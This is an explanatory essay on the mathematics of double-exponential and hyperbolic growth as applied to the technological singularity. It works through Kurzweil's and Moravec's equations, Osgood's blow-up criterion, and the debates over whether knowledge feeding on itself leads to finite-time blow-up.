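# Double-exponential growth from knowledge that feeds its own production: the equations, their assumptions and their rivals

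## Growth laws and feedback: what the terms mean

Double-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself grows exponentially. In discussions of technology, the term is mostly associated with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who argued in 2005 that computing power had grown this way through the twentieth century. The idea behind the curve is that knowledge helps produce more knowledge, so progress speeds up. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil attributes the falling price of computing to this feedback, since each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Few people deny that some such feedback exists, but they disagree about how fast it makes progress. The answers range from growth whose percentage rate falls over time to a formula that reaches infinity on a date that can be calculated.

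### The equation and its solutions

A stock is an amount present at a given moment, such as the balance of a bank account. Its rate of change is how much it gains per year. A differential equation links the two, usually by giving the rate of change for every possible size of the stock. Solving the equation means finding the size of the stock at each moment. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of the university's technology-policy centre (CITP), uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The bank always adds an amount proportional to the balance, so the money doubles about every 70 years.

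For knowledge, let W be the knowledge stock, meaning all accumulated useful knowledge squeezed into one number. The simplest equation with adjustable feedback is

dW/dt = kW^a

Here dW/dt is the rate at which new knowledge arrives, k sets the overall pace, and a is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly knowledge promotes its own production. If W doubles, new knowledge arrives twice as fast when a = 1, four times as fast when a = 2, and about 1.4 times as fast when a = 1/2. When a = 0, there is no feedback and the rate doesn't change.

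"Progress speeds up" can mean that each year adds more new knowledge than the year before, which happens for any a above zero. It can also mean that the percentage rate, the usual measure of growth, rises. That rate is dW/dt divided by W, which equals kW^(a−1), so it rises over time only if a is above 1.

To solve the equation, collect everything with W in it on one side, everything with time on the other, and integrate. For every a except 1 the result is

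W^(1−a) = W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)kt

where W₀ is the stock at time zero. If a is below 1, this rearranges to W = [W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)kt]^(1/(1−a)), which in the long run rises as a fixed power of time. This is polynomial growth. With a = 0 the path is a straight line. With a = 1/2 it rises as the square of time, a case with its own name, parabolic growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this side of the line as one where "growth decays toward zero", which is right for the percentage rate and easy to misread. Knowledge itself never stops growing, and it eventually passes any level one cares to name.

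When a = 1, the solution is W = W₀e^(kt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays at k and the doubling time at (ln 2)/k.

If a is above 1, the exponent 1−a is negative, so the left-hand side of the solution is really 1/W^(a−1). That quantity starts at 1/W₀^(a−1) and loses the same amount, (a−1)k, every year. Something that shrinks by a fixed amount each year hits zero on a definite date, and when one over a power of W hits zero, W has become infinite. The date is

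T = 1/((a−1)kW₀^(a−1))

Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and reaching infinity at a finite time is called finite-time blow-up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper on how automated research could affect an economy, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same date with k set to 1. Kurzweil also notes that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

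No value of a yields a double exponential. To get one, the feedback has to be stronger than a = 1 but weaker than a power, and a logarithm will do:

dW/dt = kW(1 + ln W)

The percentage growth rate is now k(1 + ln W). Write u for 1 + ln W. The rate of change of ln W is the percentage growth rate of W, so du/dt = ku, and u grows exponentially. Starting from W = 1, where u is also 1, this gives W = exp(e^(kt) − 1), an exponential inside an exponential. Kurzweil derives the growth equation with k = 1 from an argument about the value of networks, but he prints the solution as exp(e^t), without the −1 that the equation requires.

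Some economists have tried to settle the value of a by pure reasoning. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, recounts one such argument. It rules out a > 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, and a < 1 because knowledge would have been zero at a finite date in the past, which leaves only a = 1. Sandberg is not persuaded, and the argument seems weak, since it requires one equation to hold for all time and we don't expect that of other simplified models. The value of a therefore remains an empirical question.

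### The same start, different ends

The table below compares five growth laws. All start at W = 1 and use k = 0.0693 per year, the value at which exponential growth doubles W every ten years.

| Growth law | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 50 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic (a = 1/2) | 1.38 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 7.5 | never |
| Exponential (a = 1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 32 | never |
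| Hyperbolic, weak (a = 1.1) | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.77 | 70 | year 144 |
| Double exponential | 1.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | never |
| Hyperbolic, strong (a = 2) | 1.53 | 3.26 | 33.6 | past blow-up | year 14.4 |

At year 5 all five curves lie between 1.38 and 1.53. The exponential and the weak hyperbola are less than 1% apart. The double exponential and the strong hyperbola differ by about 1%, even though the hyperbola will reach infinity in less than ten years and the double exponential never will. These two are close because they start with the same curvature as well as the slope that all five curves share, and the remaining differences take time to build up. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, warns that an exponential looks like a straight line over a short enough span, and that this misleads forecasters. Similarly, a double exponential or a hyperbola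 looks like an exponential over a short enough span. Anyone fitting real data may also choose k freely, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart.

In year 50 of the table, the weak hyperbola has reached only 70, while the double exponential is in the tens of trillions. But the hyperbola goes to infinity at year 144, and it overtakes the double exponential a tiny fraction of a second before then. So the law with the singularity may be the slower-growing one over any stretch of time that people care about.

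Kurzweil rejects exponents above 1 on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to a double exponential, only somewhat later. By year 100 the double exponential in the table has passed 10⁴⁴³, which is not a physically plausible amount of anything. Sandberg points out that even if we colonise space, the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, so anything that needs matter must eventually slow to polynomial growth. Sandberg adds that knowledge may be less tightly bound by resources, though an infinite amount of it still cannot physically be stored in a finite region.

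### Growth laws as doubling times

The laws are easier to compare by their doubling times than by their formulas. Under the exponential law, every doubling takes ten years. Under parabolic growth, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, so successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 years.

Under the strong hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 7.2 years, the second 3.6, the third 1.8, and the tenth about five days. The total approaches 14.4 years but never exceeds it, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Finite-time blow-up means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span like this. The weak hyperbola also blows up, but more slowly. Its first doubling takes 9.7 years and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, so the total approaches 144 years.

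The double exponential's doubling times also keep shrinking: the first three are 7.6, 5.0 and 3.7 years, and the tenth is 1.3. But they shrink more and more slowly. The n-th doubling takes roughly 14.4/n years, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. A thousand doublings take 94 years and a million take 194. Princeton CITP's post makes it a condition of a literal singularity that the doubling time "eventually goes to zero". The condition should specify that the doubling time reaches zero by a finite date, because the double exponential's doubling time also approaches zero but never reaches it.

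Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated a case where a = 2 on a mailing list for futurists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, had imagined computers taking over the work of designing faster computers. They take two years to double their speed. At double speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years in total. The growth rate in this scenario is proportional to the speed already reached, which means a = 2. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this proportionality, and so to the exponent. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and he doubted that twice as many hardware researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and had never offered the scenario as plausible,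 since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

All these labels depend on what W measures. Replacing W with its square, or any other positive power, changes the value of a but keeps it on the same side of 1. Taking the logarithm of W changes the growth law itself, so that an exponential becomes a straight line and a double exponential becomes an exponential. Knowledge has no natural unit, so a claim that it grows double-exponentially is incomplete unless it specifies how to measure knowledge. A measurable quantity, such as calculations per second per dollar, need not follow the same law as the knowledge behind it.

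### Two senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The table's last row has a singularity at year 14.4. The "technological singularity" is a forecast about history, and the writers who made the phrase famous do not mean that anything will literally become infinite.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge was a mathematician, but the essay contains no equations, and the closest it comes to a growth law is the phrase "exponential runaway". In the 1998 exchange he summarized his meaning in two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither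 claim is about a rate of growth. Hanson complained that this reduced the concept to little more than big changes once superhumans arrive.

Kurzweil does discuss rates, but each time he says he does not mean literal infinity. *The Six Epochs* describes growth that remains finite but looks vertical to an unenhanced human. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider cannot easily see, and says that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". In 2024 he instead traces the word "singularity" to division by zero and to the centre of a black hole, but he still calls it a metaphor.

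Kurzweil also conceded to Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere. Unlike a hyperbola, neither an exponential nor a double exponential has a special date built into it. The "knee" that *The Six Epochs* finds in the exponential curve moves when one rescales the vertical axis. Kurzweil's date of around 2045 for the Singularity therefore has to come from a judgement about how much computing power is enough to transform human life. His own example in 2006, the early internet, also depends on a threshold, because the internet doubled every year for a long time before it was large enough to matter to most people.

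Aghion and colleagues call it a Type I growth explosion when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and a Type II explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt both terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of how AI might affect growth that also covers milder outcomes, including a fall in the growth rate. A double exponential is Type I, but so is growth whose percentage rate rises by one point a year forever. Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil as expecting Type I, which fits everything he has written on the point. They read Vinge as appearing to predict Type II, but his essay offers little support for that reading.

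Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is literally infinite progress, which few if any authors find plausible. He also worries that readers will take the word in its mathematical sense and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Newton's theory of gravity contains singularities too, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. Sandberg would likewise judge a growth model more by how well it fits the past and present than by how it behaves at the singularity. On that view, the strong hyperbola in the table could describe a real process well for thirteen years even if it is useless in the fifteenth.

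## Kurzweil's equations, premise by premise

The algebra behind the law of accelerating returns takes about a page. Kurzweil gave a first version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* restated it in 2005. Each version starts with a model that yields ordinary exponential growth, then adds one assumption to get a double exponential. The 2005 version is cleaner, so it is the better one to work through.

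### From exponential to double exponential

Here W is knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V is computing power per dollar, in calculations per second. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the bank-account equation, with a feedback exponent of 1, and its solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). V is a fixed multiple of W, so it grows at the same constant percentage rate. Kurzweil calls this a regular Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

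A constant rate did not satisfy him, because his data showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. So he added money. Let R be spending on computation (he writes N), and let it grow exponentially, R = c₃e^(c₄t). The total amount of computation is then R times V, and Kurzweil makes new knowledge proportional to that total:

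dW/dt = c₂RV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

This is a double exponential. The constant W₀ is the level that the formula approaches as t goes to minus infinity, not the stock at time zero. At t = 0 the formula gives W₀ exp(c₁c₂c₃/c₄), which is larger.

Suppose, for example, knowledge is doubling every three years at the start and spending doubles every ten. Then c₁c₂c₃ is (ln 2)/3, c₄ is (ln 2)/10, and the ratio in the formula is 10/3. If the stock at year 0 is 1, W₀ is exp(−10/3), or about 0.036.

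| Year | Spending R (year 0 = 1) | Doubling time of W | W, growing spending | W, constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 months | 28 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 9 months | 22,000 | 102 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.5 months | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1,024 |

By year 30 an eightfold increase in spending has made knowledge 13 million times greater than it would have been with flat spending.

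The 2001 essay makes the same assumptions but gets the solution wrong. It defines knowledge as the sum of everything added since time zero, with no initial stock. Taken literally, this means W stays at zero forever, because computing power requires knowledge and new knowledge requires computing power. The 2005 version fixes this by including an initial stock, W₀.

The more important slip is in the final formula, which the essay prints with the factor (C₃^(C₆·t))^(C₇·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this factor equals C₃^(C₆·C₇·t²). The logarithm of W therefore rises as the square of time, and the growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year. This is faster than exponential growth but slower than double-exponential growth. In the example above, if the growth rate doubled in the first decade and then kept rising by the same amount each decade,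 W would reach 34 million in year 30 instead of 14 billion. Sandberg repeats the slip, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and calling it double exponential. Kurzweil's forecasts do not depend on this formula, because the curve he fitted to the history of computing in the same essay is a true double exponential.

### Is computing power proportional to knowledge?

Kurzweil describes V = c₁W as a conservative assumption because innovations in computing tend to multiply each other's effects. His examples include pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last, and the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that greatly speeds up signal processing. Each multiplies V by its own factor, regardless of the others. Kurzweil (2004) states the principle generally in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*: "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive."

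This seems right as a description of engineering, but it supports a different equation. Suppose W counts innovations and each one raises V by 10%. Then V = 1.1^W, which is exponential in W. If new innovations still arrive in proportion to V, about seven of them double the computing power, so each group of seven takes half as long as the one before. As with the strong hyperbola, the formula then reaches infinity at a finite date. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who debated these models with Kurzweil and Vinge, started from an assumption of this kind and arrived at a singularity. The proportional assumption is therefore conservative, but replacing it with Kurzweil's account of innovation changes the type of growth as well as the pace.

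One could instead defend V = c₁W by defining one unit of knowledge as whatever adds one unit to V. The equation is then true by definition and has no empirical content. Eliminating W gives dV/dt = c₁c₂V, which means that computers improve at a constant percentage rate because better computers speed up the improvement. The model then depends entirely on its assumption about how computation produces knowledge.

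Even without feedback, V would grow exponentially if engineers working without computers made innovations at a steady rate and each innovation raised V by 10%. Moravec used this as his baseline, with a constant number of people working unassisted, and Sandberg identifies the result with the standard Moore's law. A constant doubling time is therefore weak evidence that computers help to design computers.

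### Does twice the computation bring twice the knowledge?

Kurzweil's evidence for dW/dt = c₂V is mostly about design tools. In his 2004 statement of the law, he recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used workstations that worked out many of the details of the next generation. This shows that some feedback existed by 2004. But the equation allows no new knowledge without computation, and Kurzweil's data go back to the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. Improvement in the early decades of that record must have come almost entirely from people, which fits the equation poorly.

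Even where computers do most of the work, doubling the computation usually brings much less than double the result. Kurzweil himself said in the exchange with Moravec that exponential increases in computing often bring only linear gains, as in chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, later found this pattern in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points of Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) in chess and 246 in Go, and it improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying it again. In chess, this is because the number of positions multiplies with each extra move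 a program looks ahead. With ten possible moves at each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead must consider a million.

Whether such returns count as logarithmic depends partly on how performance is measured. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so in terms of odds the chess result is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. Recent work on AI has the same ambiguity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability as linear in the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, and finds roughly a power law across four orders of magnitude of training computation.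 Both can describe the same progress, because when a quantity follows a power law, its logarithm is linear in the logarithm of the input. These studies test Kurzweil's assumption only indirectly, since none of them measures knowledge about building computers, but they give little reason to expect strict proportionality.

And the model needs strict proportionality. Suppose that new knowledge rises as some power p of total computation:

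dW/dt = c₂(RV)^p

With V still proportional to W and spending constant, the feedback exponent is p. For p = 0.6, knowledge then grows in the long run as time to the power 2.5, which is slower than any exponential. If spending instead grows exponentially at rate c₄, knowledge settles into plain exponential growth for any p below 1, at the rate pc₄/(1−p), which rises as p approaches 1. With spending doubling every ten years and p = 0.6, knowledge ends up doubling every 6.7 years. Any p above 1 gives finite-time blow-up, so the double exponential occurs only at p = 1.

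Computing power can also grow double-exponentially without any increase in spending. Suppose innovations multiply computing power, V, while knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of V. These two departures from Kurzweil's assumptions cancel. The logarithm of V is proportional to W, so W grows exponentially and V grows double-exponentially. None of Kurzweil's own derivations uses this argument, but it may be more realistic than the one he published.

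### Where the second exponential comes from

In the model with growing spending, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂R, so it is proportional to spending, R. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending rises by the same amount each year, the result is the t² law that the 2001 essay printed by mistake. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and knowledge grows double-exponentially. If spending levels off, growth becomes exponential again, at the rate it has reached by then. The second exponential therefore comes from Kurzweil's assumption that spending grows exponentially, R = c₃e^(c₄t).

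A growth model can reasonably include an exogenous input. Without the assumption about spending, Kurzweil's equation is dW/dt = c₁c₂RW, the form the economist Paul Romer gave the production of ideas in 1990. But acceleration that depends on growth in R is poor support for the claim that progress accelerates because knowledge feeds on itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in exogenous inputs. Kurzweil's model does not meet this definition, because with R fixed, the growth rate of W stays the same however large W becomes.

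Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes a second feedback loop in which spending depends on progress. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which gives it a second level of exponential growth. In his equations, however, spending (R) depends only on the date. Moravec and Sandberg both objected that spending should rise with knowledge, and Sandberg pointed out that knowledge would also benefit the population and the economy that supply the resources.

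If one writes the verbal version into the model, the double exponential disappears. Let R = W^η, where η is the input response, so that η = 0.1 means that a doubling of knowledge raises spending by about 7%. Then

dW/dt = c₁c₂W^(1+η)

and the feedback exponent is above 1 for any positive η. If knowledge is doubling every three years at the start, the formula reaches infinity after 43 years when η = 0.1 and after about four years when η = 1. Sandberg concludes that any positive feedback from W to spending would produce a finite-time singularity. That is a little too strong. If spending rises only with the logarithm of knowledge, as 1 + ln W, growth is double exponential and the formula stays finite at every date.

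Figures from a lecture by Kurzweil (2007) allow a rough test of both versions. He reported that information technology had grown by 18% a year in constant dollars for 45 years, even though the same money bought twice as much capability each year. He attributed the growth to new uses that open up as prices fall, noting that hardly anyone would have bought an iPod for $10,000.

Growth of 18% a year for 45 years multiplies spending by about 1,700. If spending is exogenous and enters as in Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate of computing power should also have risen about 1,700-fold. That would have cut the doubling time from the two years he gives for the early 1960s to about ten hours by 2007, but he reports that it fell only to about one year.

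The endogenous version does no better. If spending rises by 18% while computing power doubles, η is about 0.24 and the feedback exponent is 1.24. With a doubling time of one year in 2007, the formula gives infinite computing power in 2013.

So at least one part of the equation must be much weaker than Kurzweil assumes. Extra spending may bring far less than a proportional gain. For a 1,700-fold increase in spending to only double the growth rate, the returns to research input (λ) would have to be about 0.09, which means that ten times the money speeds up progress by about a quarter. Alternatively, further improvements may get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. These figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

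The same doubt applies to the blow-up. Spending clearly seems to respond to progress, and in AI the loop is visible within single companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which help to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues call such effects "self-evidently already occurring". But a spending response guarantees a singularity only if the rest of the loop is as strong as Kurzweil assumes. If new knowledge rises as the power p of total computation, the feedback exponent becomes p(1+η). With p = 0.6 and η = 0.24, that is about 0.74, so growth is slower than exponential even though progress attracts money.

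### The network argument

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also reaches the double exponential by a route on which spending plays no part. Kurzweil adds a term to the equation for exponential growth:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil justifies the extra term as a network effect. He takes the benefit to each of a network's n users as proportional to ln n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n ln n. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to him increases but does not double. He contrasts this with Metcalfe's law, Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe's rule of thumb that a network's value rises as n².

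Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) also argued, in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, that n² is a significant overestimate. Their main reason, according to the news report on their work in the Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), is that connections are not all equally valuable. In the report's example, if two networks of about a million members each merge, Metcalfe's law doubles their combined value, while the n ln n rule adds only 5%. One simple way to get the logarithm is to suppose that a user's second-best contact is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n, grows roughly as ln n.

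The choice of rule decides the growth law. If the extra term were W² instead of W ln W, a solution starting from W = 1 would reach infinity at t = ln 2, about 0.69 in the model's unit of time. The evidence on real networks is not settled. Metcalfe, in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, replied that nobody had tested either rule numerically and that both "connected" and "value" are hard to quantify. According to *Metcalfe's Law*, a later online commentary, data from Facebook and Tencent fit something much like n². If that is right, and if the analogy with knowledge holds, Kurzweil's argument would lead to the mathematical singularity he wanted to avoid.

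The network analogy is the weaker part. A network's value is what it is worth to its users at a given moment, whereas dW/dt is the rate at which existing knowledge produces more. A large telephone network is worth more than a small one, but it does not grow faster for that reason alone. Getting from value to rate takes three assumptions, none of which Kurzweil defends: that each piece of knowledge gains from the rest, as a network's users do; that this gain consists in usefulness for making new discoveries; and that researchers turn that usefulness into discoveries at a constant rate, however much is already known.

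Kurzweil's appendix introduces the logarithm by observing that past trends match a double exponential and that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. W ln W is a natural choice for growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Because he chose the term with past trends in mind, the model's fit to the history of computing cannot count as further support for it.

The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t) instead of exp(e^t − 1). The printed version solves a slightly different equation, dW/dt = W ln W, and is larger by a constant factor of e, about 2.7, at every date. Measuring knowledge in units e times smaller turns one equation into the other, so both express the same law, and growth is double exponential either way.

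Kurzweil treats the network model as a second way to derive the same growth, but the cause of growth differs between the two models. In the network model the growth rate is 1 + ln W, which rises as knowledge accumulates even if spending does not increase. That meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a self-sustaining acceleration. If spending on computation stopped growing for a few decades, the spending model would predict a constant growth rate, while the network model would predict a rising one.

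### Biological evolution

Kurzweil presents the law as a property of any evolutionary process, not just computing, and his 2004 statement calls biological evolution the quintessential case. DNA recorded successful designs so that later experiments could build on them, and the body plans that appeared in the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, gave evolution a base for developing organs such as the brain. According to the 2001 essay, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian took tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil sees technology as continuing the same acceleration by faster means.

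The equations contain nothing specific to evolution, such as mutation, selection, inheritance or a population of organisms. They would apply equally to anything that grows in proportion to its own size and to some outside input. It is also unclear how to translate them into biology, because V is calculations per second per dollar and R is money. The model with growing spending could describe life on Earth only if some counterpart of R had grown exponentially for billions of years, and Kurzweil does not identify one. He names two resources that evolution draws on, the order it has already built up and the disorder of its surroundings, but neither has a symbol in the model.

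The biological claim therefore rests on the dates of milestones, which can be read in different ways. Sandberg describes a set of evolutionary turning points that the forecaster Theodore Modis collected from various sources. Modis found that the growth of complexity they implied best fitted a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. In reply, Modis criticized Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent.

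## Where double-exponential growth ends and finite-time blow-up begins

Kurzweil wanted growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, and he had to choose his terms carefully to get it. Hans Moravec instead started with models that reach infinity at a finite date and weakened them to see when the infinity would disappear, which took more weakening than he expected.

### Moravec's models

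In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, so that V = e^W. He chooses units that set all the constants to 1. His baseline is steady human research, dW/dt = 1, which gives V = e^t, the ordinary Moore's law.

Now let computers do all the research, so that dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, the rate of change of V is V times that of W, which makes dV/dt = V². This is a feedback exponent of 2 in computing power, and the solution is

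V = −1/t

Time t starts negative and runs up to zero, when V becomes infinite. Knowledge, W = ln(−1/t), becomes infinite at the same moment but grows much more slowly. With t in years, V rises about 32-million-fold between one year and one second before the end, while W rises from 0 to 17.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). With j Moore's-law doubling times left before the singularity, V = 1/(2^j − 1), while Moore's law on its own would give 1/2^j. If the doubling time is two years, the two curves differ by only 0.1% twenty years before the singularity, and computers do as much of the research as people only when two years are left. A long, steady record of Moore's law is therefore no evidence against this model.

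Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because innovations are not independent. A lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge takes computation. He then tried V = e^√W and V = e^(W^(1/4)), and both still produced a singularity.

The finite-time blow-up also survived a much weaker assumption, V = W². Here each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so V is the computing power of the whole world. With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + V and W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Only V = W reduced growth to an exponential. Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² too hard to solve and left them open.

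He filled the gap four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes an exponent slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n. Starting from W = 1,

dW/dt = W^((n+1)/n) gives W = (n/(n−t))^n

This formula becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.001 at t = 1000. As n grows, the formula approaches e^t and the singularity comes later, but there is one for every finite n. For an exponent of 1.001, the singularity hardly matters in practice, because W has already passed 10³⁰⁰ by t = 500.

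An exponent of exactly 1 still leaves room for a logarithm:

dW/dt = W(1 + ln W) gives W = exp(e^t − 1)

dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)² gives W = exp(t/(1−t))

The first is Kurzweil's double exponential. The second is infinite at t = 1, because u = 1 + ln W, which grows exponentially in the first case, now follows du/dt = u². W blows up exactly when u does, so the original question about W now applies to u. Raising the logarithmic factor to the power (n+1)/n again produces a singularity at t = n. Moravec could also get faster growth without a singularity by multiplying the right-hand side of the first equation by 1 + ln(1 + ln W). That gives a triple exponential, and another factor with one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple one.

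### Osgood's criterion

A single test covers all these cases. The mathematician W. F. Osgood published it in 1898, and Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion*, give a clear modern statement. Suppose dx/dt = f(x), where f is positive. Growing from x to x + dx takes a time of dx/f(x), so the time needed to go from x₀ all the way to infinity is

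T = ∫ dx/f(x), integrated from x₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, x blows up at exactly that time, and if it is infinite, x stays finite at all times. The table applies this test to laws with x starting at 1 in each case.

| f(x) | Time to reach x | Time to reach 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 2(√x − 1) | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | never |
| x | ln x | 230 | never |
| x√(1 + ln x) | 2(√(1 + ln x) − 1) | 28.4 | never |
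| x(1 + ln x) | ln(1 + ln x) | 5.44 | never |
| x(1 + ln x)(1 + ln(1 + ln x)) | ln(1 + ln(1 + ln x)) | 1.86 | never |
| x(1 + ln x)^1.1 | 10 − 10(1 + ln x)^(−0.1) | 4.20 | 10 |
| x(1 + ln x)² | 1 − 1/(1 + ln x) | 0.996 | 1 |
| x^1.1 | 10 − 10x^(−0.1) | 10.0 | 10 |
| x² | 1 − 1/x | 1.00 | 1 |

Growth is double-exponential only if x and the logarithmic factor are both raised to exactly the power 1. A lower power of x gives polynomial growth, and a higher one gives a finite-time blow-up. If the power of the logarithmic factor is 1/2, ln x rises as t + t²/4, which is the kind of growth Kurzweil printed by mistake in 2001. If it is 1.1, x blows up in finite time. The coefficient of the logarithm doesn't need an exact value, since the law x(1 + c ln x) gives a double exponential for every positive c.

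There is no fastest growth law that avoids finite-time blow-up. If a law never blows up and takes time T(x) to reach x, multiplying its growth rate by 1 + T(x) shortens that time to ln(1 + T(x)). This time still grows without limit as x increases, so the new law doesn't blow up either. Applying this step repeatedly to exponential growth, where T(x) = ln x, gives double-exponential growth, then triple-exponential growth, and so on up Moravec's ladder.

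There is no "function still barely faster than linear" on the edge of a singularity, which Moravec imagined might come from multiplying all the nested logarithms together. Repeatedly replacing T with ln(1 + T) shrinks any finite time towards zero, and the infinite product is infinite for every x above 1.

All this assumes that growth depends only on the stock. Kurzweil's first route to the double exponential avoids one of the two exact values by adding spending that grows independently of the stock. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend Osgood's test to cases where an outside input that changes over time multiplies f(x). Growth then blows up in finite time only if the input's total over all time exceeds Osgood's integral. For f(x) = x the integral is infinite, so spending that is finite at every date cannot turn exponential growth into a blow-up.

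A shrinking input, however, can prevent a singularity. Suppose that knowledge following a law with a = 2 would reach infinity after 14.4 years at constant input. If the input instead falls by 8% a year, all future input adds up to only 12 years' worth at the starting level, so knowledge levels off at about six times its initial stock.

Random disturbances matter less. Foondun and Nualart (2019), in *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations*, show that adding Brownian noise, the standard model of continuous random disturbance, does not change whether a blow-up occurs when f is positive and never decreases. The noise can still change when it occurs.

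### What depends on the units

Suppose one person measures knowledge as W and another as U = W^m, where m is positive. If dW/dt = kW^a, then

dU/dt = mkU^(1 + (a−1)/m)

With a = 2 and m = 10, the second person finds an exponent of 1.1. Both people are right, and they agree on the blow-up date because U becomes infinite exactly when W does. For example, Moravec's formula (n/(n−t))^n is the n-th power of n/(n−t), which grows with an exponent of 2, and both become infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how knowledge was measured.

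On a logarithmic scale, such as chess ratings, a double exponential in computing power would appear as a plain exponential. A finite-time blow-up would still appear as a blow-up, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity when the quantity does.

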